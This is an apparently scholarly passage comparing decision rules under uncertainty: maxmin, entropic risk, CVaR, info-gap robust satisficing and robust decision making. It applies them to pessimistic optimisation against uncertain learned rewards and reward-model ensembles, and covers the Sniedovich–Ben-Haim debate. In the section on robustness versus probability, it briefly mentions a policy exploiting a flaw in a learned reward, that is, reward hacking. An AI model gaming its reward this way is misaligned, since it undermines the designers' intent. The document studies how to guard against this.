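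Under a maxmin rule, one remote possibility can also determine the choice. If the designers at α = 1.2 added a reward function under which B was worth −10, the agent would switch from B to A, however improbable they thought that function was.

### Deriving entropic risk

When a set has a sharp edge, an error just inside it counts as fully possible and an error just outside it counts as impossible. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a softer rule, which they brought into economics from robust control, a branch of engineering. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) describes an adversary who may pick any probability distribution but incurs a penalty for each one. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for distributions inside the set and infinite for those outside. Entropic risk results from making the penalty proportional to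 KL divergence.

Hahami and colleagues apply this to learned rewards. Let p(r) be the agent's belief about the true reward r of an option. The adversary replaces p with another distribution, Q, and pays β points of reward for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The option's value is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

value = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }

Here E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q. The minimum can be found in three steps.

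1. Define Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and a new distribution, Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r = −β ln[Q*(r)/p(r)] − β ln Z.
3. Put this expression for r into the total. The terms in p cancel and leave β KL(Q‖Q*) − β ln Z.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, and the option's value is

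value = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The tilted distribution Q* is the agent's belief with the weight of each reward multiplied by a factor that grows as the reward falls. If one reward is β points lower than another, its relative weight increases by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A drop of 10 points therefore multiplies the relative weight by about 22,000 when β = 1 and by about 2.7 when β = 10.

Hansen and Sargent point out that an agent with no adversary produces the same ranking if it trusts p and maximizes the expected value of −exp(−r/β). Under this utility function, each extra point of reward is worth less than the last. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether the agent distrusted its probabilities or trusted them and disliked gambles.

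### Entropic risk with normal errors

If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces exactly to

value = estimate − σ²/(2β)

Taking the error scales of 1, 3 and 8 as standard deviations gives these values:

| β | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.95 | 6.55 | 8.80 | C |
| 5 | 3.90 | 6.10 | 5.60 | B |
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.50 | −20.00 | A |

The agent chooses C when β is above 5.5, B when it is between 1.33 and 5.5, and A when it is below 1.33. The deduction is proportional to the square of the error scale. C's error scale is 8 times A's, so its deduction is 64 times as large. Under maxmin, it would be 8 times as large.

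The adversary's penalty for distorting beliefs explains the difference. For normal errors, tilting lowers the average by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. At β = 5, the adversary lowers C's average from 12 to −0.8, and adding the penalty of 6.4 gives the total of 5.6. The adversary uses 1.28 nats of distortion on C but only 0.18 on B and 0.02 on A, because the same distortion lowers the average reward more when the belief is more spread out.

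Suppose instead that the adversary faces no penalty but is limited to a divergence of k nats for each policy. The worst average is then the estimate minus √(2k) times the error scale. A limit of 0.72 nats is therefore the same as maxmin with α = 1.2, and the agent chooses B. Hansen and Sargent show that this kind of limit satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) had already related the games used in robust control to maxmin expected utility.

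Designers need a way to choose the penalty or the budget. Hansen and Sargent suggest calibrating it using the link between KL divergence and how easily two distributions can be distinguished from data. Designers could then guard against distortions too small for their data to rule out. But for a policy like C, with few comparisons behind it, the data may rule out very little.

### From the average to the worst case

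For beliefs that are not normal, a series expansion shows what else matters:

value = mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

The third cumulant, κ₃, is negative when the belief has a longer tail on the bad side, and a negative κ₃ lowers the value. The fourth, κ₄, is positive when extreme results in either direction are more common than under a normal distribution, and a positive κ₄ also lowers the value.

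As β grows, the adversary's penalty for distorting the belief rises, so all the corrections shrink and the value approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty nearly disappears, and the value falls to the lowest reward that the belief allows. If p is normal, there is no lowest reward, so the value of every policy falls without limit. The agent then ranks policies almost entirely by their error scales and picks the one with the smallest.

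Hahami and colleagues use these results to connect three rules that researchers already applied to reward ensembles. A reward ensemble is a group of separately trained learned rewards, and researchers use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The first rule takes the average of the members' scores, which is the limit for large β. The second takes the lowest score, which is the limit for small β. The third takes the average minus λ times the variance, which is the formula for normal errors when λ = 1/(2β).

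The paper also derives a mirror image of entropic risk, β ln E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the value of uncertain options. The derivation treats a response as "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), averages that probability over the possible values of r, and applies Bayes' rule. With β = 5, this formula gives C a value of 18.4 instead of 5.6. An agent therefore becomes cautious because of the added adversary, not simply because it applies Bayes' rule to an uncertain reward.

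### An ensemble with two dissenters

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the rules with an ensemble in which eight members give a suspicious response a high score and two give it a low one. If the high score is 10 and the low score is 0, the average is 8 and the sample variance is 160/9, or about 17.8. The next table compares the exact entropic-risk value with the variance formula. The last column gives the tilted distribution's combined weight on the two low scores, which is 20% before tilting.

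| β | Exact value | Variance formula | Weight on the low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.92 | 7.91 | 22% |
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.11 | 40% |
| 5 | 5.88 | 6.22 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.89 | 99.98% |

At β = 1 the exact value is −ln(0.8 × e⁻¹⁰ + 0.2) = 1.61. The adversary puts nearly all the weight on the zeros, so the average reward is close to zero. Almost all of the value comes from the penalty for raising the zeros' share from 20% to nearly 100%, which is ln 5 = 1.61 nats at one point per nat.

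The variance formula gives about −0.9, which is below every member's score, so no reweighting of the ten scores could produce an average that low. The formula fails because it assumes a normal distribution with the same variance as the scores, whose tail reaches far below zero. Adding the κ₃ term would lower the value further, to about −17. At β = 5 the formula's value is instead slightly too high, because it doesn't account for the disagreement being all on the low side.

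Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, arguing that a few members give unreliable estimates of the higher terms. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. This is a good reason not to estimate κ₃ and κ₄ separately, but the exact formula doesn't require that. It uses the scores directly, and its result always lies between the lowest score and the average. When β is small and a minority of members flag a response as bad, the exact formula looks like the safer default.

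The exact formula has its own weakness in small samples. On average it overestimates the value, because an ensemble may contain no member that detects the problem. If 20% of the reward models that designers might train would score a response at 0 and the rest would score it at 10, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing only models that score it at 10. Every rule would then value the response at 10.

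Each of these rules also needs a belief that reflects the real uncertainty, but a single learned reward gives only one score, with no spread. Hahami and colleagues describe getting a spread from either an ensemble or a Bayesian treatment of the reward model's last layer, which produces a normal distribution directly. They add that the usual training method gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes the model's confidence less reliable. To keep the difference, they suggest training on graded preferences with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

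### One adversary or many

Hahami and colleagues apply entropic risk to each response separately, which can make an agent more pessimistic than its beliefs justify. Suppose response X is worth 10 and response Y is worth 0, or the reverse, and the agent considers both cases equally likely. At β = 1, each response alone has a value of 0.69. If the agent gives each response half the time, it earns an average of 5 in either case. An adversary who distorts the agent's belief about which case is true, as in one of Hansen and Sargent's versions, cannot lower this average, so the policy's value is 5. If a separate adversary acts on each response, X and Y can both be bad at once, and the policy's value is still 0.69.

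The second calculation assumes a situation the agent knows is impossible, but it is easier to build into training. The designers only have to replace each response's score with a lower one, and can then use the same training method as before.

### Heavy tails and CVaR

Entropic risk gives an option a value of minus infinity when very low rewards are not rare enough. The formula averages exp(−r/β), which grows exponentially as the reward r falls, so the average is infinite if the probability of low rewards shrinks more slowly than that. This happens at every β when the lower tail follows a power law, as in Student's t-distribution. An agent cannot rank several such options against each other, because they all have the same value.

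An entropic-risk value calculated from a finite sample is always finite, even when the exact value is minus infinity. Suppose 999 of 1,000 draws from a belief about a reward equal 10 and one equals −50. The mean is 9.94, but the entropic-risk value at β = 1 is about −43. One draw determines almost the entire result, and the next sample might not contain it. The variance formula can also mislead. It gives a moderate deduction for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the variance is finite, but the exact entropic-risk value is minus infinity.

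For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of results. At the 10% level, the 1,000 draws have a CVaR of 9.4, the average of the single −50 and 99 of the tens. CVaR also corresponds to an adversary, but a more limited one. At the 10% level, the adversary can multiply the probability of any result by at most ten, so it can raise the probability of the −50 from 0.1% to at most 1%.

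With normal errors, CVaR subtracts a fixed number of error scales from each estimate, so it ranks policies in the same way as maxmin:

| Worst fraction averaged | Error scales subtracted | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | C |
| 25% | 1.27 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 | B |
| 10% | 1.75 | 2.2 | 1.7 | −2.0 | A |

CVaR is finite whenever the mean is, but it can still be hard to estimate. Ruan and colleagues compared it with value at risk (VaR), the cutoff where the worst fraction of outcomes begins. They simulated two actions with heavy-tailed rewards, one slightly better than the other, and gave the decision-maker 1,000 samples of each. The decision-maker identified the better action more often with VaR than with CVaR, and the gap widened as the tails grew heavier. VaR is steadier because it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are, which is a serious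 omission for an agent that might find a catastrophic flaw in its learned reward.

Small ensembles make the problem worse. With ten members, the worst 10% is a single score, so CVaR at that level is the minimum. Designers who want to know more about the tail need many more members or a belief they can sample many times.

### Two different KL penalties

KL divergence appears twice when designers train a policy with entropic risk. It measures how far the adversary distorts the belief about rewards, and it also measures how far the new policy moves from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues write β for both coefficients and set them equal for simplicity, while noting that they do different jobs. With η for the penalty on leaving the reference policy, the best policy is

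π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(value(y)/η)

where value(y) is the entropic-risk value of response y. Raising β makes the agent less pessimistic about rewards. Raising η keeps it closer to the reference policy, whatever it believes about rewards.

We can treat A, B and C as three responses that the reference policy gives equally often. Without pessimism, their values are the estimates 4, 7 and 12. At η = 1, the trained policy gives C 99% of the time. Raising η to 5 reduces this to 64%, but C is still the most common response because η doesn't change the order of the values. With η back at 1 and entropic risk at β = 5, the values become 3.9, 6.1 and 5.6, so the policy gives B 58% of the time, C 35% and A 6%.

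The penalty on leaving the reference policy also applies to rare responses whose rewards are well understood. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million tries, η keeps that answer unlikely even if its quality is certain. A common response with a very uncertain reward gets no extra penalty from η, and only entropic risk lowers its value.

Setting the coefficients equal gives designers one fewer number to tune and fixes λ at 1/(2β), but it also ties pessimism to optimization pressure. A large shared coefficient keeps the policy near the reference but makes the agent almost indifferent to uncertainty, while a small one makes the agent very pessimistic and lets the policy move much further away. Designers who want both strong pessimism and a policy close to the reference have to set the coefficients separately. Hahami and colleagues allow for this by making one coefficient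 a multiple of the other.

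## Is robust satisficing maxmin under another name?

A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses policy B, and so does a maxmin agent that considers errors up to 1.2. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, argues that such agreement arises because info-gap is a special case of Wald's rule. He set out to prove this in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007). Ben-Haim's 2006 book called info-gap "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty", and Sniedovich objected that neither this book nor its 2001 predecessor mentions Wald's rule.

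### Sniedovich's proof

Maxmin has three ingredients: the decisions open to the agent, the states Nature may choose from once the agent has decided, and the payoff. The payoff need not be a reward in the ordinary sense, and a decision can have several parts. Sniedovich uses this freedom to rebuild info-gap as follows:

| Maxmin | Info-gap |
|---|---|
| Decision | An option q together with a horizon α |
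| States open to Nature | Every u in the set of size α |
| Payoff | α if R(q, u) ≥ r, otherwise 0 |

In effect, the agent claims that option q is safe up to a horizon of α, and Nature looks for an error within that horizon that would make the claim false. The agent's payoff is α if no such error exists and zero otherwise. The threshold r only determines which of these two payoffs the agent receives.

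With a threshold of 3, an agent that chooses policy B and claims a horizon of 1 gets a payoff of 1, because Nature can lower B's reward only to 4. If the agent claims 1.5, Nature can lower the reward to 2.5, so the claim fails and the payoff is zero. Because the sets are nested, a claim that fails at one horizon fails at every larger one. An option's worst payoff therefore equals the claimed horizon α up to the option's robustness and is zero beyond it. The best claim is 1.00 for A, 1.33 for B and 1.13 for C. These are the info-gap robustness values, so an agent that maximizes its worst payoff picks B, as the robust satisficer does.

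Nature's options here depend on the α that the agent has picked, whereas in a textbook maxmin problem they are often the same for every decision. Sniedovich regards this difference as a technicality. The result is the same if Nature can choose any u and the agent receives α whenever u falls outside the horizon the agent picked.

*A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (Sniedovich 2011) generalizes the proof. Suppose an agent maximizes f(y) subject to a condition that must hold for every u in a set. This becomes a maxmin problem if the payoff is f(y) when the condition holds and minus infinity when it fails. Info-gap is the case in which y is the pair (q, α) and f(y) is α. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* also equates info-gap robustness with the "radius of stability", an older measure of how far a system's parameters can move before the system fails.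 It separately objects that info-gap examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate.

### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim (2010) argues that the two strategies are different because they can lead to different decisions. Suppose the designers know that errors could reach 2. At that horizon, A guarantees a reward of 2, B guarantees 1 and C guarantees −4, so a maxmin agent picks A. But suppose the designers need a reward of 3, which no policy can guarantee at a horizon of 2. A robust satisficer with the same information picks B, which still delivers 3 for errors up to 1.33, while A delivers it only for errors up to 1.00.

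This can happen only when robustness curves cross, as A's and B's do. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves for a linear model that two curves cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. Even then, the two agents can agree. If the threshold were 2 instead of 3, both would choose A, though for different reasons.

The 2008 paper adds that only the maxmin agent has to know how large the errors could be. Extreme errors are usually what people know least about, so Ben-Haim thinks it unwise to let the decision depend on a guess about them.

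However, Ben-Haim's example depends on treating every shortfall from the threshold as equally bad. By choosing B over A, the satisficer gives up one point of guaranteed reward at a horizon of 2 to reach 3 over a wider range of errors. This makes sense if a reward of 2 is as useless as a reward of 1, as it might be for a firm that has to break even. If a larger shortfall does more harm, A may be the better choice.

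Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as a maxmin agent. Suppose the satisficer picks the option with the highest robustness, α*. If rewards vary continuously with the errors, that option's worst reward at α* equals the threshold. No other option can have a higher worst reward at α*, because it would still meet the threshold under a slightly larger error and so would be more robust. The chosen option is therefore also a maxmin choice at α*. With a threshold of 3, α* is 1.33, and the worst rewards there are 2.67 for A, 3.00 for B and 1.33 for C, so both rules choose B.

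Ben-Haim adds that the decision-maker doesn't have the observer's freedom. Someone who believes that errors could reach 2 can't decide to believe that the limit is 1.33 just because that would make the maxmin result acceptable.

Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, had already attacked the comparison behind this reply, which also appeared in a paper by Davidovitch and Ben-Haim. The maxmin agent in that comparison has a fixed horizon and no threshold. Sniedovich writes that Wald's rule doesn't require a fixed horizon, and that a model without the threshold obviously can't reproduce info-gap. He argues that the failure of this one model therefore doesn't show that every maxmin model fails.

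Both arguments are correct, because they compare different things. Sniedovich shows that info-gap fits the maxmin format, which refutes the claim that it is radically new. The fit also undermines Ben-Haim's statement that info-gap is not a worst-case analysis because the sets usually grow without limit. Each set has its own worst case, and calculating an option's robustness requires finding it. Ben-Haim accepts that, as a result, techniques for solving maxmin problems can often compute robustness too.

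But the maxmin format is so broad that knowing an agent fits it doesn't help much in predicting how the agent behaves. A plain maximizer also fits Sniedovich's general theorem, if f is the estimated reward and the condition always holds. Designers need to know whether the agent maximizes its worst reward or its robustness, and which number they have to supply. In Ben-Haim's example, fixing a horizon and fixing a threshold produce different agents.

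### Matching thresholds, horizons and β

For a given set of options and estimates, designers can still translate a setting for one rule into a setting for another. A satisficer's choice changes at the thresholds where two options' robustness lines cross, and a maxmin agent's choice changes at the horizons where those same lines cross. Under entropic risk, with the error scales treated as standard deviations, the choice changes where two options' risk-adjusted values are equal.

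| Choice | Threshold | Horizon α | Entropic-risk β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 2.5 | Above 1.5 | Below 1.33 |
| B | 2.5 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.33 to 5.5 |
| C | 4 to 12 | Below 1 | Above 5.5 |

A low threshold therefore corresponds to a large horizon and a small β. All three make the agent cautious, and a designer who saw only one choice could not tell which rule produced it.

The translation holds only until something changes. Suppose one agent starts with a threshold of 3, another with a horizon of 1.2 and a third with a β of 5, so that all three choose B. The next table shows what they choose after various changes if their settings stay the same.

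| Change | Threshold 3 | Horizon 1.2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
| All error scales double | B | A | A |
| All error scales halve | B | C | C |
| All estimates fall by 2 | C | B | B |
| All estimates rise by 2 | A | B | B |
| D (estimate 5, scale 1) and E (estimate 10, scale 4) become available | D | E | E |

When all the error scales double, the two pessimistic agents switch to A. The satisficer keeps B, because only the relative sizes of the scales affect its ranking. Its designers could notice that B's robustness had fallen to 0.67 and lower the threshold, but an agent with a fixed threshold would still choose B.

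The satisficer's choice depends instead on the general level of the estimates. If they all fall by 2, even A's estimated reward is below 3, and C becomes the most robust way to reach 3. The satisficer becomes bolder when its prospects worsen and more cautious when they improve. Such shifts don't change the pessimists' choices, which depend only on differences between policies. This is a practical problem for a learned reward, because a version with 2 added to every score would fit the comparisons used to train it equally well. Switching to that version would change the satisficer's choice unless the designers also added 2 to the threshold.

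The rules also respond differently when the available options improve. The satisficer uses the improvement to gain safety, choosing D because it reaches the threshold with a robustness of 2.00, against 1.75 for E. The maxmin agent uses it to gain reward, choosing E because it guarantees a reward of 5.2 at a horizon of 1.2, while D guarantees only 3.8.

### A satisficing choice that no maxmin agent makes

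The observer's translation always works for info-gap, but it can fail for the newer form of robust satisficing, which minimizes fragility. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives a counterexample with three options. Its numbers are costs, so lower is better, and γ is the size of the error.

| Option | Predicted cost | Worst cost at error γ |
|---|---|---|
| x¹ | 0 | 2γ |
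| x² | 1 | 1 + γ |
| x³ | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.77γ |

A maxmin agent chooses x¹ if the horizon γ is below 1 and x² if it is above 1. It never chooses x³ at any horizon. At γ = 1, for example, the worst-case cost is 2.27 for x³ and only 2 for the other two. A satisficer with a cost target of 0.5 rules out x², whose predicted cost is already above the target. Of the other two, x³ has the lower fragility, 1.77 against 2, so the satisficer chooses x³.

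The same thing happens among A, B and C if B's estimate is 6 instead of 7. A maxmin agent then chooses C for horizons below 1.14 and A for larger ones, so it never chooses B, and neither does an info-gap satisficer. But with a threshold of 5 and no limit on the errors, the fragility rule chooses B, because A's estimate is too low and C's error scale is too large. Entropic risk also chooses B for β between 2 and about 4.6, because it penalizes C relative to B much more than maxmin does. The earlier table's translation between horizon and β therefore depends on the particular numbers.

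The counterexample is possible because the agent must pick one of three separate options. If it could mix x¹ and x² equally, the mixture would have a predicted cost of 0.5 and a fragility of 1.12, well below that of x³. The satisficer would choose the mixture, and so would a maxmin agent at a horizon of about 0.75.

Kurtz and van Parys prove that a match always exists under the following conditions:

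- The options form a closed, bounded set in which any two can be blended, and a blend costs no more than the weighted average of its parts.
- The possible values of the uncertain quantity also form a closed, bounded set that allows blending, and the cost is continuous and is concave in that quantity.
- The measure of error is convex, and the target is neither unattainable at the estimate nor looser than the best cost the agent could guarantee against every possible error.

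At least one of the satisficer's best choices is then also a maxmin choice at some horizon. If the cost is strictly concave in the uncertain quantity, all of them are. Without strict concavity, poor choices can tie with good ones. In one of the paper's examples, the agent picks a number x between 0 and 2, and its cost is (x − 1)² plus an unknown amount that it can't influence. The best choice is x = 1, but with a target of 0.25, every x from 0.5 to 1.5 has the same fragility, so the rule ranks them equally. A designer who minimizes fragility should therefore break ties in favour of the choice with the lower estimated cost.

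A language model's policy can satisfy the blending condition because designers can average the response probabilities of two policies. Expected reward is then linear in both those probabilities and the rewards of the responses. The counterexample matters more for an agent that must commit to one of a few fixed plans.

It also shows how little Sniedovich's theorem requires. Minimizing fragility fits his general format, with y as the pair (q, k) and −k as the quantity to maximize. The satisficer who picks x³ is therefore a maxmin agent in his sense, even though an agent that minimized its worst cost would not pick x³ at any horizon.

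Even when two rules choose the same option, they can offer different guarantees. Kurtz and van Parys tested both rules on a problem in which a buyer chooses among 50 items with uncertain costs to meet a weight requirement as cheaply as possible. For every target, the satisficer chose one of the maxmin solutions. When costs were normally distributed, the maxmin solutions with the best balance between average and worst cost came from very small uncertainty sets that contained none of the test cases, so their maxmin guarantees covered none of those cases. The satisficer's guarantee covers errors of every size, although it weakens as they grow.

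### One pricing problem solved both ways

*From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) compares the two approaches on a standard problem in economics. A seller has one item and doesn't know what the buyer would pay for it. The seller's best guess is that buyers' valuations are uniformly distributed between $0 and $1, but the true distribution may differ. The maxmin seller maximizes the worst expected revenue over all distributions within a distance r of the guess. The satisficing seller sets a target τ for expected revenue and minimizes fragility.

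Both sellers should draw a price at random from a range, with lower prices in the range more likely than higher ones. For every r there is a τ that makes the two sellers use exactly the same prices. When the prices come from a single range, from u to w, the matching target is

τ = worst-case revenue + r / ln(w/u)

With the uniform guess and r = 0.031, the maxmin seller draws prices between about $0.28 and $0.72 and has a worst-case revenue of $0.20. The formula gives a matching target of about $0.232. This agreement is expected from Kurtz and van Parys's result, since random pricing lets the seller blend any two pricing schemes.

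Ma and colleagues then set the target equal to the maxmin seller's worst-case revenue, which they consider a common choice in practice. With a target of $0.20, the satisficing seller draws prices from a wider range, about $0.14 to $0.86. The results for three kinds of buyer are:

| Buyer's valuation | Chance of buying, satisficing | Chance of buying, maxmin | Average payment, satisficing | Average payment, maxmin |
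|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 31% | 0% | $0.06 | $0.00 |
| $0.50 | 70% | 62% | $0.20 | $0.23 |
| $0.75 | 93% | 100% | $0.34 | $0.46 |

All three buyers gain more on average from the satisficing seller. If half of all buyers value the item at $0.25, 30% at $0.50 and 20% at $0.75, both sellers earn about $0.16 per buyer. The paper proves that every buyer does at least as well under satisficing for a broad class of initial guesses, including uniform and normal distributions. In simulations with other true distributions, the satisficing seller tended to earn more when the target was high and most buyers had low valuations. The maxmin seller did better when targets were lower or low valuations were less common.

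These differences come from the choice of target. By the paper's formulas, a target of $0.20 matches a maxmin seller with r = 0.135, more than four times the 0.031 used in the comparison. The satisficing seller reaches more low-valuation buyers because its target makes it guard against much larger errors. A maxmin seller with r = 0.135 would offer the same prices. The buyers' advantage would disappear if the satisficing seller raised its target to $0.232.

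## Does the more robust choice succeed more often?

Policy B is the most robust at a threshold of 3, but robustness is not a probability, so B may not be the policy most likely to reach that threshold. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim proves three "proxy theorems" that give conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to reach the threshold.

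### When robustness tracks probability

The version that best fits policies A, B and C appears in Technion's *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020). It compares errors after dividing each by its option's error scale:

z = (true reward − estimate) / error scale

The theorem applies when z has the same probability distribution for every option and two options both have estimates at or above the threshold. The more robust of the two is then more likely to reach the threshold.

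The proof takes one step. An option reaches the threshold τ when z is at least (τ − estimate) / error scale, which is its robustness with a minus sign. Therefore

P(reward ≥ τ) = P(z ≥ −α̂)

With a larger α̂, more values of z count as success, so the probability of success cannot fall. It stays the same only if z has no chance of landing between the two options' cut-offs. For example, if no error could exceed its scale, all three policies would be certain to reach 3.

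Nobody has to know which distribution the errors follow, as long as all the options share it. The next table gives each policy's chance of reaching 3 under two distributions, using the error scales as standard deviations.

| Policy | Robustness | Chance with normal errors | Chance with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 84% | 79% |
| B | 1.33 | 91% | 88% |
| C | 1.13 | 87% | 82% |

Under the theorem, the policy most likely to succeed is not always the most cautious one. If the designers needed a reward of 6, C would be both the most robust policy and the most likely to succeed, with a 77% chance under normally distributed errors, compared with 63% for B.

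Another of Ben-Haim's theorems covers two options whose rewards depend on the same unknown number. Both rewards must rise with that number, or both must fall. The info-gap sets must grow smoothly, and neither the sets nor the number's probability distribution may depend on the agent's choice. In Ben-Haim's example, with his numbers scaled up, an animal has ten hours left to feed and a site that yields exactly 10 calories an hour. A second site should yield about 11, with an error scale of 1. The animal needs 95 calories to survive the night. If it moves after four hours, the second site must yield at least 9.17 calories an hour, and if it moves after one hour, at least 9.44. The later move is more robust, at 1.83 against 1.56. It also succeeds whenever the earlier move does, so no probability distribution could make the earlier move more likely to succeed.

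Technion's notes also give a broader version for any loss that depends on a single unknown, without requiring the losses to move in the same direction. A counterexample contradicts it. Suppose the estimate of the unknown is 0. One option succeeds if the true value is at most 1, so its robustness is 1. Another succeeds if the true value is at least −2, so its robustness is 2. If the true value never exceeds 1 and has a 30% chance of being below −2, the less robust option always succeeds, while the more robust one succeeds only 70% of the time.

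### When it does not

Policies A, B and C each have their own unknown reward, so the success of one doesn't guarantee the success of another, and their ranking by probability of success depends on the shapes of their error distributions. Suppose B has a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw in the learned reward, in which case its true reward is 1, and an 80% chance of a true reward of 8.5. Its average and standard deviation are still 7 and 3, so its robustness is still 1.33, but it reaches the threshold only 80% of the time. If the errors of A and C remain normal, A succeeds 84% of the time and C 87%, so the most robust policy is the least likely to succeed.

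The reversal happens because B's errors have a different shape from the others', not just because they are skewed. If all three policies had a 20% chance of falling two error scales short of their estimates, and otherwise exceeded them by half an error scale, each would have an 80% chance of reaching 3. Learned rewards make differences in shape likely. Errors may be roughly symmetrical for responses like those in the training data, while an unfamiliar response with a high score may be very good or a case of reward hacking.

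Ben-Haim's most general theorem covers cases where the loss or reward always rises or always falls as a single uncertain quantity increases. In these cases, the more robust option is also more likely to succeed if and only if the info-gap sets and the true distribution meet a condition he calls coherence. Roughly, a change of option that makes success more likely must also leave more room between the edge of the set and the point of failure. Coherence fails in one of his examples. The decision-maker picks a number r, and the loss follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/r, so a larger r makes large losses rarer. But the info-gap sets run from 0 to r times the horizon, as if a larger r made large losses more plausible. If the largest acceptable loss is 1, increasing r from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 63% to 86% but cuts the robustness from 1 to 0.5.

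It seems that a decision-maker would have to know something about the distribution that info-gap treats as unknown to choose coherent sets. Ben-Haim suggests that competition can select for coherent sets, because animals or firms that happen to have them survive more often, even if they never learn why. He also accepts that the conditions need not hold in practice. The evolutionary argument is plausible for an animal whose ancestors faced the same choice thousands of times, but it gives less support to designers who must judge the error scale of an untried policy.

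Sniedovich argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) that "maximizing the chance" of an acceptable outcome means nothing in a model without probabilities. He quotes Ben-Haim's own 1994 remark that the tolerance for error "has no connotation of likelihood." The proxy theorems partly answer this objection, because they assume that a probability distribution exists, though the decision-maker doesn't know it. Where no such distribution exists, the theorems give no reason to prefer the more robust option.

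### Robust satisficing as a standard of rationality

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, defend robust satisficing without relying on the theorems. Their main example is a student with offers from six colleges. The textbook method is to score each college on factors such as location, social life and field biology, weight the scores by importance, and choose the highest total. But the student may misjudge the biology department or lose interest in biology, and nobody can foresee whether the student will get along with a roommate. Attaching a probability to each mistake only adds guesses. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend asking which college would still be satisfactory if the guesses were badly wrong.

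Schwartz and colleagues present robust satisficing as a norm, a standard for how people should decide. Simon justified satisficing by people's limited capacity, so an ideal reasoner would still maximize. Schwartz and colleagues argue that unlimited capacity would not help in the student's case, because the necessary probabilities cannot be specified. They draw the same conclusion about saving for retirement, where someone who wants $1 million should ask which investments would provide it under the widest range of conditions.

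They also apply the rule to some choices where probabilities are available. Several excellent colleges may have expected values too close to tell apart, yet differ in how good they would be if things went wrong. A student can then choose between them on robustness.

This is a better argument against expected utility than for a threshold, because a student who cannot calculate expected utilities could still use maxmin. Schwartz and colleagues reply, as Ben-Haim does, that people may be unable to specify the worst outcome. They add that minimax insures against disaster, whereas their rule aims for a good-enough result across many possible futures. But their rule still treats every shortfall as equally bad, which doesn't suit an investor who would be almost as happy with $900,000. In an earlier review of the paper, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich objects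 that the theory takes the threshold as given, although a sensible threshold depends on how much robustness must be given up to reach it. Ben-Haim's advice to set the threshold after seeing the robustness curve partly answers this objection, but it leaves the trade-off to the decision-maker's judgement.

Schwartz and colleagues also claim that robustness can be compared without judging probabilities. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them before the student regrets the choice. This comparison is convincing only if a biologist is about as likely to leave one college as the other. If all three at Brown were about to retire and the one at Swarthmore had just arrived, Swarthmore would be the safer choice.

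### Does robustness bring the probabilities back?

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this difficulty for Robust Decision Making (RDM) instead of info-gap. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed RDM at the RAND Corporation. Its analysts use a computer model to simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. One early study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate.

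The philosophers think RDM is well motivated. A policy that is best under one's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence allows. Maxmin expected utility avoids this but makes the choice depend on a single extreme distribution. RDM also takes moderate distributions into account by favouring a policy that does acceptably under more of the distributions.

Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge concerns the word "more". When there are infinitely many distributions, comparing the sizes of two groups requires a measure, which assigns a weight to each group. If that measure is itself a probability, the decision-maker has a single probability after all, an objection they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage. For example, if someone considers every share of black balls from 40% to 60% equally likely in Ellsberg's unknown urn, averaging over the shares gives a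 50% chance of drawing black.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A probability measure applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the whole set of distributions represents the rational state of mind, and no member is correct. On that view, a measure over the set would not be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that this reply fits RDM poorly. RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. They also usually count futures instead of distributions, and exactly one future will happen.

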